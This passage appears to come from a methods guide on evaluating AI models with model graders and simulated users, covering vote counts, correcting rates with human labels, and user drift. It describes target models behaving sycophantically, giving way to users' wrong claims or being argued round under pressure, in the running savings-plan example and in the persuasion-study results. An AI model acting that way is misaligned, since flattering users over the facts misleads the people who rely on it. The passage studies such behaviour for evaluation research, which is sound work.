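For 50 transcripts and a *d* of 5%, averaging five readings of each transcript reduces the standard error due to grader inconsistency from 2.2 percentage points to 1. Extra readings don't reduce the variation between conversations, so how many are worth doing depends on the rest of the study design.

A majority vote estimates the grader's most likely verdict, which can change the reported rate. For example, in a set of 50 transcripts, a grader might flag five 90% of the time, 20 others 30% of the time, and the remaining 25 never.

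| Verdicts per transcript | Expected rate, averaging | Expected rate, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 3 | 21% | 18% |
| 11 | 21% | 13% |
| Very many | 21% | 10% |

The reported rate falls by half as the votes increase, even though the target and the grader stay the same. Two studies of the same model would report different results if one used three votes and the other used eleven. Whether 10% or 21% is closer to the truth depends on the 20 doubtful transcripts. If they are clean and the grader sometimes misreads them, voting removes false alarms. If the target gave in in many of them and the grader usually misses it, voting also removes the few verdicts that correctly flag it.

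Voting improved balanced accuracy on SummaC, measured against human labels. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries.

| Grader | One run (mean ± standard deviation) | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 ± 2.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Haldar and Hockenmaier's table shows that three sampled verdicts are better than one verdict, whether sampled or deterministic. It hardly supports their conclusion that switching sampling off harms accuracy, because the losses compared with a single sampled run are 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had already warned against relying on a single deterministic verdict.

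The number of votes needed for a reliable verdict depends on the question. Yagubyan drew smaller sets of verdicts from the 50 trials and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. One verdict matched 86.6% of the time. Three votes were enough for 90% and eleven for 95%, averaged over all the questions. If every question had had the mean flip rate of 13.6%, three votes would have reached 95%. Near-ties needed the most votes. When the minority share is 44%, eleven votes produce the right majority only 66% of the time. For the 15 questions with the highest flip rates, 50 votes were not enough to reach 95%. It may be more honest to record such a case as undecided than to keep adding votes until one side wins.

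The target of eleven votes applies when individual verdicts need to be right, for example when each flagged transcript goes to a human reviewer. A study that reports only an average over hundreds of transcripts needs far fewer, because the flips cancel across transcripts as well as across votes.

When the provider reveals token probabilities, a researcher can calculate a grader's expected numerical score from one call instead of calling it repeatedly. If the grader gives a 50% probability to a score of 6, 30% to 7 and 20% to 5, the expected score is 6.1. *TrustJudge* uses expected scores in this way. With Llama 3.1 70B as the grader, its methods reduced the share of cases in which numerical and pairwise grading contradicted each other from 23% to 15%. The calculation removes less of the noise when the grader reasons before it scores, because the probabilities then depend on the particular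 reasoning it wrote in that call.

When a threshold turns scores into verdicts, the result also depends on whether the researcher combines the readings before or after applying it. Suppose three readings of a transcript give scores of 5, 5 and 9, and a score of 6 or more counts as a failure. The mean score is 6.3, so the transcript fails. It passes by majority vote, two to one. If the researcher averages the three verdicts instead, the transcript adds a third of a failure to the total.

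## Grader errors that repetition does not remove

Suppose a grader in the sycophancy study treats any apology as giving way. The target apologises for its tone but repeats that the savings plan contains a mistake, and the grader marks this as giving way in nine readings out of ten. A thousand readings would give the researcher a very precise estimate of that 90% rate, but most of the readings would still be wrong, because the target did not give way.

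A single score is the sum of four parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true value} + s_g + h_{gt} + e$$

The severity $s_g$ is the amount grader *g* adds to or subtracts from every transcript's score, $h_{gt}$ is the error from its misreading of transcript *t*, and *e* is the chance variation of a single call. Repeated calls average out only *e*. When one grader scores both target models, severity cancels in the comparison between them, but misreadings cancel only if they are equally common for both.

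### Different graders, same text

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, measured how much one grader's scores vary on repetition and how much different graders' scores vary, using a benchmark of German public-sector tasks. GPT-4o mini scored 200 outputs per task ten times each, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeated scores for the same output had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on which quality was scored. When GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 each scored the same outputs, the standard deviation across the three graders was 0.100 to 0.221. The between-grader variance was therefore about 5 to 17 times larger. Dalerci and colleagues describe it as 2 to 4 times larger, but that is the ratio of the standard deviations.

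Part of this disagreement arises because some graders score more harshly than others. Mistral Large 3 gave an average of 0.898 for faithfulness to the source text, and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. But the graders also ranked the outputs differently, with average rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.68, so adjusting for harshness would not make them agree. GPT-4o mini and Llama applied different definitions of "faithful". GPT-4o mini marked an answer unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link outright, whereas Llama accepted links that a reader could infer.

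*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap in a study where graders scored emotional-support conversations from 1 to 10. Noise was 0.095 between two runs of one grader and 1.439 between graders. The two kinds of noise were almost uncorrelated (0.05) across 2,565 cases, so a researcher cannot use reruns to find the conversations that graders dispute, since a grader can score those consistently.

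*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) gives the most complete breakdown, based on an essay-scoring audit preregistered and run in August 2026. Twelve graders each scored 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays three times, at temperature 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essays and essay topics | 60.2% |
| Grader severity | 16.7% |
| Graders reacting differently to particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
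| Repeated calls | 7.8% |

About 40% of the variance is unrelated to the essays, and even infinitely many calls to each grader would remove only about a fifth of that, the 7.8% that comes from replication. Sunkavalli reran part of the study at temperature 0 and found that the original temperature setting had caused between 38% and 100% of the replication variance, depending on the grader. Lowering the temperature changed average severity by at most 9 points in 1,000.

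The graders' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below it, yet all twelve correlated with the human scores about equally well (0.47 to 0.56). A researcher who chose a grader by its correlation with people would not have seen this difference. Updating a grader can matter as much as replacing it, since moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the scores by 133 points. The human reference here is weak, because the essays came from practice websites that don't document their markers. On a set of English essays with two trained markers each, the markers' averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the graders' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Standard deviations are a fairer comparison, because a range over eleven graders is bound to exceed the gap between two people, but the graders' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the markers'. Sunkavalli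 capped replies at 100 tokens, which left no room for reasoning before the score, and graders that reason might agree better.

The choice of grader can affect scores more than the trait being measured does. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, combined eleven open models with various prompts and scoring rules into 880 preregistered raters and applied them to 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in symptom scores, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Some of the models were small and ranked participants badly, which inflates the 30.0% figure. But pairs of raters that each met a common standard of accuracy still gave opposite screening decisions for 40% of participants.

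Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders at temperature 0, including several that were at the frontier in April 2026. On JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers, the graders' agreement with the answer key ranged from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the sixteen graders that took both the repetition and the bias tests, with a test-retest score of 0.992. It also had the strongest preference for one answer position, which it chose about 69% of the time even though each pair appeared in both orders. Its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.289. Rank also varied by test, with Llama 3.3 70B placing fifth on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench.

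Chance agreement probably explains only part of a headline result from Norman and colleagues, that raw agreement with people on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every grader. They attribute the gap to chance, but if the three verdicts were equally likely, 85% raw agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.78, and the graders' values were nearer 0.48. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties.

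### Safety graders against human labels

These studies mostly concern quality, correctness or clinical scores, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked graders that decide whether an answer is harmful against 6,642 human labels. The answers came from four open-weight models responding to 100 harmful requests under five testing procedures. People scored each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired labellers for the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-not decisions.

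They then compared four published safety graders with the human labels on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The graders' average accuracy is given as 57% in one passage of the paper and 53% in another. Moving the decision threshold did not help much. One grader's scores for a Llama model had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the testing procedure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of harmful from harmless answers.

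This result depends heavily on which answers people labelled. The researchers had people label only the answers that a separate grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. StrongREJECT had therefore misjudged every harmless answer in the set, and the set lacked the plain refusals that any grader gets right. Like Zhu and Zhang's near-ties, the set tests graders on hard cases. The same four graders would look far more accurate on a full set of transcripts.

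The result still undermines published rates, which count flagged answers. People judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper gives 78% for that count, but the two percentages are evidently swapped.) The researchers corrected each reported rate by multiplying it by the grader's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that people also called harmful. In one comparison, the testing procedure with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. This adjustment corrects for false alarms but not for missed cases, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had passed.

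A panel of different graders averages out differences in how strictly they grade, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In this audit, the four graders were sometimes nearly unanimous but wrong about a type of request. On answers that all the other graders had misjudged, a grader's accuracy fell well below its usual level, in one case to 17%. If the errors were independent, its accuracy would not have fallen. Disagreement between graders is therefore a lower limit on their error.

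### Correcting a rate with human labels

If people label some of the transcripts, the researcher can estimate how often the grader errs and work backwards to the true rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean transcripts that it passes. With a true rate *p*, the grader flags real cases and clean ones in these proportions:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)$$

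Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for screening tests. The earlier grader flips 5% of its verdicts, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. It flags misbehaviour in 6.8% of transcripts, so the true rate is (0.068 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.018/0.90, or 2%.

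The answer is very sensitive to the specificity. At 97% the same observed rate implies a true rate of 4.1%, and at 93% it implies slightly less than zero. A researcher who estimates specificity from 100 clean transcripts has a standard error of about 2 points, so all three values are plausible. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance of the corrected rate with this uncertainty included:

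$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here *r* is the observed rate among *n* transcripts, $q_0$ is the specificity, estimated from $m_0$ clean transcripts, and $q_1$ is the sensitivity, estimated from $m_1$ real cases. With 1,000 transcripts and exactly known error rates, the 95% interval around 2% runs from 0.3% to 3.7%. If the error rates are estimated from 100 labelled transcripts of each kind, the interval runs from zero to about 7%. Nearly all of the extra width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so for a rare behaviour most of the labels should go to clean transcripts. The paper's rule for dividing the labels gives about 14 clean transcripts for every real case here, which cuts the standard error from 2.5 percentage points to 2.0.

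At such low rates, the researcher may do better to use human labels alone. Two hundred human labels on randomly chosen transcripts would estimate a 2% rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point. By the paper's formula, a grader with 95% sensitivity and specificity gives a better estimate than the human labels used to check it only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%, even if it grades an unlimited number of transcripts. In the paper's tests on Chatbot Arena votes, none of the seven graders was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone.

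The correction also fixes only the rate and does not identify which 49 of the 68 flagged transcripts are clean. Sunkavalli found the same limit with scores. Under the harshest of the cheap graders, 56% of all essays failed a 600-point threshold that they passed by the human reference. Subtracting the grader's average offset, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed. In Lin's study, 40 labelled participants were enough to raise the raters' accuracy from 61% to 75% and halve their disagreement, but the decision still depended on the rater for one participant in five.

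### When the error rates do not carry over

The formula is valid only if the grader errs equally often on the transcripts used to check it and the transcripts it measures. In the earlier example, a grader that flips 5% of its verdicts on A and 7% on B turns a true rate of 2% for both into measured rates of 6.8% and 8.7%. If the researcher checks the grader only on A's transcripts and uses that error rate to correct both measurements, A's rate becomes 2.0% and B's becomes 4.1%. The correction widens the false gap from 1.9 points to 2.1.

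The growth comes from the denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J. It is 0.9 for this grader, so dividing by it enlarges a mismatch in the observed rates only slightly. With a J of 0.3, the mismatch would more than triple. Fiedler found a case of this on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 but two graders scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened these false gaps to 33 and 22 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both graders were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. For one of them, J was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma, barely better than guessing. Using separate error rates for each model removed the statistically significant wrong result, but the intervals were too wide to be useful.

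Error rates can also change between the labelled sample and the test data. Lin calculated each rater's average offset on one set of interviews and subtracted it from that rater's scores on a related set. The typical share of participants flagged fell from 51% to 23%, although 34% had reported symptoms above the threshold. A safety grader checked on plain refusals and blatant compliance will likewise seem more accurate than it is on borderline transcripts. The safest labelled sample is a random one from the study's own transcripts, with enough from each target model to estimate that model's error rates separately.

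### Many model labels and a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* skips the error rates and estimates the average mistake directly. The researcher takes the grader's rate over all transcripts and subtracts the amount by which the grader exceeds people on the labelled ones. Suppose people label 200 random transcripts and find 4 cases where the grader flags 14. The grader is 5 points too high, so its 6.8% becomes 1.8%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this estimate has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels instead and decides how much weight to give the grader:

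$$\hat p = \bar H + \lambda\,(\bar G_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar G_{\text{labelled}})$$

$\bar H$ is the rate according to people and $\bar G$ is the rate according to the grader. The weight λ shrinks towards 0 when the grader is poor, so a useless grader does little harm to the estimate. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ was the only method that put Gemma ahead, though by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

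Subtracting the average mistake works only if the labelled sample has the same mix of cases as the rest. If a researcher builds a labelled set with equal numbers of real cases and clean transcripts, the 95% grader misses as many cases as it falsely flags, so its average mistake is zero and the estimate stays at 6.8%. The sensitivity and specificity formula would still return 2%, which is the main argument for it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adds that most of these methods assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results, so a researcher who picks the next comparison after seeing the last needs a different version.

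*Design-based supervised learning* allows an uneven sample as long as the researcher sets the odds. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for social scientists who feed model labels into regressions. In their simulation, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their method replaces each label with

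$$\tilde Y = g + \frac{R}{\pi}(H - g)$$

where *g* is a prediction based on the model's label, *H* is the human label, *R* is 1 if a person labelled the transcript and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher chose it for labelling. A transcript with a one-in-seven chance of selection stands in for seven, so its correction counts seven times. The regression can include which target model produced each transcript, which makes the method suitable for comparisons. It remains valid even if the grader is badly biased, provided that every transcript had a known chance of selection above zero.

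This freedom is useful when the behaviour is rare. With 200 human labels available for 1,000 transcripts, the researcher can have people read all 68 flagged transcripts and a random 132 of the other 932. The table compares this with the alternatives for a grader with 95% sensitivity and specificity. The last row uses the usual variance formula for a stratified sample, and the other rows use Chen and colleagues' formulas. For the 30% rate, the last row assumes 100 labels on flagged transcripts and 100 on the rest.

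| How the researcher uses 200 human labels | Standard error, true rate 2% | Standard error, true rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, random sample | 1.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| PPI++ | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Design-based, flagged transcripts oversampled | 0.5 | 1.9 |

When the behaviour is common, using the grader makes every method's estimate more precise. When it occurs only 2% of the time, the grader's labels differ from human labels more often than the behaviour occurs, so the two simpler corrections add more noise than they remove. A weak grader may add nothing, however common the behaviour is. Lin's prediction-powered intervals were 25 percentage points wide, compared with 27 for intervals from the 40 human labels alone.

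Readers need to know which method a study uses. Fiedler asks authors to state whether a rate is corrected, how many human labels the correction rests on and whether the target models share those labels. Fiedler also asks them to report the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model. If J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the nicest result. Norman and colleagues would add at least three reruns, a test with the answers in both orders and a second benchmark of a different kind.

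### Human labels are noisy too

All of these methods treat the human label as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* states this explicitly and assumes that people either agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure. But people often disagree. Lin cites a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists disagreed about the same videotaped interviews. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched the human vote in 68% of chatbot comparisons, and some of the other 32% must be comparisons on which a second voter would have disagreed with the first.

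Huang and colleagues argue from this that human ratings of qualities such as warmth are too unstable to serve as an anchor, and they validate their graders partly by checking that different model families agree. This is a reasonable test of whether a score depends on one company's model, but it cannot rule out mistakes that the families share, which the safety audit found. The audit's own human labels are also debatable, because an answer counted as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when the instructions would not have worked. A grader with a stricter definition of harm would therefore score lower even if it understood every answer correctly.

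A correction estimates the rate that the human labellers would have reported had they read every transcript. If they wrongly flag 1% of clean transcripts, a true rate of 2% comes out as 3%. That is a sizeable error for a rare behaviour, but it is smaller than the uncorrected grader's, and the researcher can reduce it. Psychiatrists responded to their disagreements with explicit criteria and structured interviews, and the trained essay markers in Sunkavalli's data had close average scores. Where there is a fact to check, such as whether the target opened a file, a second reader can catch most slips. In the design-based sample, that reader is best used first on the 132 unflagged transcripts, because each represents seven and a single false alarm among them would raise the estimated rate by 0.7 points.

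## Simulated users

A grader's mistakes do not change the transcript, so a researcher can ask people to label it again. But a simulated user helps write the transcript, so if it gives in too soon or volunteers the answer, relabelling cannot show how the target would have behaved with a different user.

### What a simulated user works from

A simulated user is a language model with instructions that the target never sees. One widely used set belongs to τ-Bench, a family of tests in which an AI agent handles customers' requests. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) lists the contents of the instructions as a persona, a goal, the facts the customer knows and does not know, and standing rules, such as revealing information only when the agent asks. The simulated user reads the conversation so far and writes the next message, and the agent replies, perhaps after looking up an order. This repeats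 until the simulated user ends the conversation or reaches a turn limit. Ordinary code then checks the shop's database and the agent's answers, so these tests need no grader.

Other instructions leave the simulated user far more to make up. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated user a side to argue and a plan for raising the pressure over five turns, but the simulated user makes up the arguments. An auditor that also plays the user has to invent even more.

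A model fills such gaps differently in each run. In *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), an agent has to get desk lamps built in Cairo while another model simulates the workers, the shops and the city. In one early trial, 14 completed lamps went undelivered because the simulating model wrote that workers without internet access could not find the client's address. In another trial, the workers reached it easily. Before each trial, Ahmed and Khalil now write down the facts most likely to matter. They keep whatever real workers had observed the same in every trial and draw the rest at random for each seed, such as how much stock an unvisited shop has. The savings-plan scenario could specify the user's income, age and reason for trusting the plan in the same way.

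### How small differences grow

Each message becomes part of the input for every later one. Suppose two conversations about the savings plan are identical until the simulated user objects to the target's correction. In one, the user writes that the total looks right. In the other, the user writes that an accountant has checked the total. If the target has a 10% chance of giving way on each of the next four turns in the first conversation and a 30% chance in the second, the chance that it gives way at least once is 34% in the first and 76% in the second. The difference grows from 20 percentage points on each turn to 42 over the four turns because giving way on any one turn counts.

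Some tasks don't magnify differences like this. A customer who wants a refund can get it by several routes, and the database ends up the same. An argument has no such fixed end state. When Nogueira and colleagues scored 289 conversations turn by turn, the target's verdict was the same on all five turns in only 31.5% of them.

Ahmed and Khalil adapt a standard result from reinforcement learning that limits how far such errors can add up:

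$$|\text{real score} - \text{simulated score}| \le R_{\max} \sum_t \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_t]$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the simulator's largest error in the probability of any event at step *t*. For a pass/fail test, $R_{\max}$ is 1, so a simulated user with an error of 0.02 on each of ten turns could shift the pass rate by up to 20 percentage points. This is a worst case, and Ahmed and Khalil do not estimate the errors. But because errors can add up across turns, a simulated user that seems accurate message by message can still distort a long conversation.

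### Changing only the user

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o as the agent in 115 retail tasks from τ-Bench, with four models each playing the customer in turn. Each combination ran three times.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% ± 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% ± 1.9 |
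| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% ± 3.5 |

The gap between the two Claude models is 8.9 points. With three runs each, its standard error is $\sqrt{(3.3^2 + 3.5^2)/3}$, or about 2.8 points, so the gap is 3.2 standard errors. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is less convincing than it would normally be. A t-test, which allows for this, gives a p-value of about 0.03. The pair is also the most extreme of six possible pairs, and correcting for that by multiplying the p-value by six gives 0.2.

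This correction is stricter than necessary because it uses the run-to-run variation of only two customers. Pooling all four gives a standard deviation of 2.7 points. By Tukey's test, which is designed for the largest gap among several means, chance would produce a gap of 6.9 points or more only 5% of the time. So the difference is probably real, though its size is likely overestimated because it is the largest of six gaps.

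Seshadri and colleagues point out that newer models may have seen the test's tasks in training, so a stronger model is not necessarily a more helpful simulated customer. They also suggest that results may be steadier when the same model plays both sides, since GPT-4o had the smallest standard deviation. Three runs are too few to tell, because two equally variable customers would show a ratio of standard deviations as large as 3.3 to 1.2 about 23% of the time.

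Jain and Sandhu provide stronger evidence that the choice of simulated user matters. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and ran each of seven simulated users once on the same 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. Treating the runs as independent gives that gap a standard error of about 0.03, which overstates the noise because all the users had the same tasks. The gap is still nearly five times the standard error, too large to be explained by picking the most extreme of 21 pairs.

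### Simulated customers and real ones

Neither comparison shows which simulated customer is most like a person. To find out, Seshadri and colleagues had more than 200 Americans play the customer in 18 of the tasks. To cover a range of difficulty, they chose three tasks for each possible number of agent successes, from zero to five, in five runs with a simulated customer. The agent's average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% with people.

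The averages are similar, but the differences at individual success levels are larger, averaging 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how those tasks were selected. If the agent solves a task 20% of the time, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Five more runs with the same simulated customer would therefore have produced some successes on those tasks too. Comparing people with new simulated runs would have removed this effect.

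With human customers, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customer matched the second group less closely (an average gap of 20.3 points, against 11.7 for the first). Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones, and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. Most human failures began with something the customer did, such as misunderstanding the task.

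Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 people and 31 simulated customers on the same 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. Luck probably contributed to the 77.8%, because it is the highest of many results. The more telling result is that the agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

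Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode". GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give more details at once, so the agent didn't have to ask for them. The agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with people, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute that to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

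Simulated users are probably cooperative because developers train most language models to be helpful assistants, and a prompt to play a customer only partly overrides this training. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models 735 real conversations in which the user had left after the eighth turn, and asked them to predict when the user would leave. GPT 5.4 named the right turn 3.9% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 10.7%, while picking one of the eight turns at random would have been right 12.5% of the time. Jeong and colleagues also found a direction in a model's internal activations that is associated with user-like behaviour, and the signal along it weakened as simulated conversations went on. A simulated user may therefore behave less like a user by the tenth turn than in the first.

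A simulated customer can behave more like a person without producing more realistic results. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote a persona prompt to include what they had learned about real customers, some of the simulated customer's habits became more like people's, but its success rates became less like theirs. GPT-4o was far too polite, yet its success rates at different levels of difficulty differed from people's by only 9.6 points on average. Two groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points on the same measure, so even a perfect simulated customer could hardly have done much better. The 15.1-point difference reported by Seshadri and colleagues has no such baseline, so some of it may be ordinary variation between people.

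### The same conversation twice

The persuasion test by Nogueira and colleagues measures how much a result depends on the run and how much on the choice of simulated user. It covers 38 topics, such as gun access and vaccine safety, in Brazilian Portuguese. For each topic, a simulated user talks to the target as someone who agrees with a claim, as someone who disagrees and as someone undecided. A grader then labels the target's last reply as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or a refusal.

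Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 conversations twice with the same settings, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulated user and Qwen3.5 as the grader. The two verdicts matched in 117 cases, or 79.1%. They also ran 300 conversations with eight different models as the user. On average, two of these models led to the same verdict about 73% of the time. Changing the user therefore added only about 6 percentage points of disagreement to the 21 points from rerunning the conversation.

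Even that 6-point difference is uncertain. The 79.1% comes from 148 pairs and has a standard error of 3.3 points, and the 73% comes from a different sample of conversations. The true effect of changing the user could be anywhere from zero to about 13 points.

The 21 points include some noise from the grader, because each conversation received a new verdict. When Nogueira and colleagues had Qwen3.5 regrade 299 existing transcripts with a reworded prompt, 8% of the verdicts changed. Subtracting that 8% leaves roughly 13 points for the conversation, more than for either the grader's inconsistency or the change of user. But switching to a different grader can matter as much as running a new conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with Qwen3.5 on 10% of the same transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 on 13%, and Grok 4.2 on 22%.

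The simulated user and the target both sample their replies, and each reacts to what the other says. If the target gives way in one run and holds firm in the next, the simulated user may have argued differently, or the target may be inconsistent, which is something the study is meant to measure. Rerunning whole conversations cannot separate these explanations.

The persuasion results seem to conflict with those from τ-Bench, where the choice of simulated customer clearly mattered, mostly because the studies compare different things. When a hundred tasks are rerun, the changes in verdicts largely cancel, as a grader's flips do. A customer who consistently makes the task easier shifts many verdicts in the same direction, so those shifts do not cancel. Variation between runs can therefore be the largest source of noise in a single verdict even when the choice of simulated user matters more for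 the average.

Nogueira and colleagues advise readers to allow for an error of about 20% in a single topic's result. Their topic labels are less stable than that, because each combines several conversations. A target counts as sycophantic on a topic only if it sides with both the user who agrees and the user who disagrees. If each verdict has a 79% chance of repeating, independently of the other, both repeat only 63% of the time.

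This noise doesn't threaten the main finding that targets were more sycophantic when users argued their side than when they asked for the target's opinion. The median share of topics with a sycophantic label rose from 50% to 79%, and the share rose for 12 of the 13 targets. The result for the exception, Kimi K2, is less certain. Nogueira and colleagues single it out for becoming less sycophantic under argument, but its share fell by only three topics, from 12 (31.6%) to 9 (23.7%).

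A stronger simulated user can also change the comparison between targets. Where a target had seemed to hold an opinion, Claude Opus 4.6 argued it round to the other side 71% of the time, compared with 59% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For Mistral Large 3, the rate fell from 94% with Opus to 61% with Haiku. Three more resistant targets stayed between 6% and 27% whichever user they met. The gap between Mistral Large 3 and those targets therefore depends heavily on who does the arguing. (The rates may overstate persuasion, because a single conversation determined whether the target held an opinion in the first place.)

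### When the condition changes the user

A simulated user can behave like a different person with each target, even when the researcher gives it identical instructions. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this *user drift* in *The Illusion of Intervention*. In their example, two health-coaching agents are tested with a simulated user described in the prompt only as a 30-year-old man. The user starts to reply like a serious athlete when one agent talks about exercise in technical terms, but turns into someone who rarely exercises when the other agent keeps things general.

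A language model learns from text in which people's traits are correlated with their situations. Athletes have more technical conversations about exercise than most people, so a model that reads a technical conversation infers that the user is probably an athlete. The inference is reasonable, but it lets the agent's messages affect the simulated user's history, which in a real experiment is fixed before the agent writes anything.

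Let *l* be what the prompt specifies about the user, *x* everything else about that person, *c* the condition (such as which agent the user meets) and *y* the outcome. In a randomised experiment with people, the average outcome under condition *c* is

$$\int \mathbb{E}[y \mid c, x, l]\; P(x \mid l)\, dx$$

The mix of people, $P(x \mid l)$, is the same under every condition, because chance alone decides who meets which agent. A simulated experiment gives

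$$\int \mathbb{E}[y \mid c, x, l]\; P(x \mid l, c)\, dx$$

The mix of simulated users now depends on the condition, as in an observational study where people choose their own treatment. The measured effect is the true effect plus a selection bias, which is the difference in outcomes due only to the different mix.

Suppose athletes are satisfied with either agent 60% of the time and other people 80% of the time, so the agents are equally good. If simulated users become athletes 70% of the time with the technical agent and 30% of the time with the general one, the technical agent will satisfy 66% of its users and the general agent 74%. This false gap of 8 points will appear in every repetition of the study.

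To detect drift, Lin and colleagues use *negative control outcomes*, a method from epidemiology. A negative control is something the condition cannot affect, such as the user's race or citizenship. After each conversation, they ask the simulated user about such a trait in a separate branch, so that the question does not influence the main result. If the answers differ between conditions, the simulated people differ too. The total variation distance measures by how much:

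$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_z \left| P(z \mid c_1, l) - P(z \mid c_2, l) \right|$$

Here *z* runs over the possible answers. The distance is 0 if both conditions produce the same mix of answers and 1 if they have no answers in common.

Lin and colleagues tested six models as simulated users. In one experiment, the user read a statement for or against making border security a priority and then said how urgent it was to reduce illegal immigration. In two others, the user said how likely they were to read a book or watch a film after talking to an agent that praised or criticised it. The prompt gave only the user's age and sex. Most models simulated 100 such personas, with 30 trials per persona in each condition.

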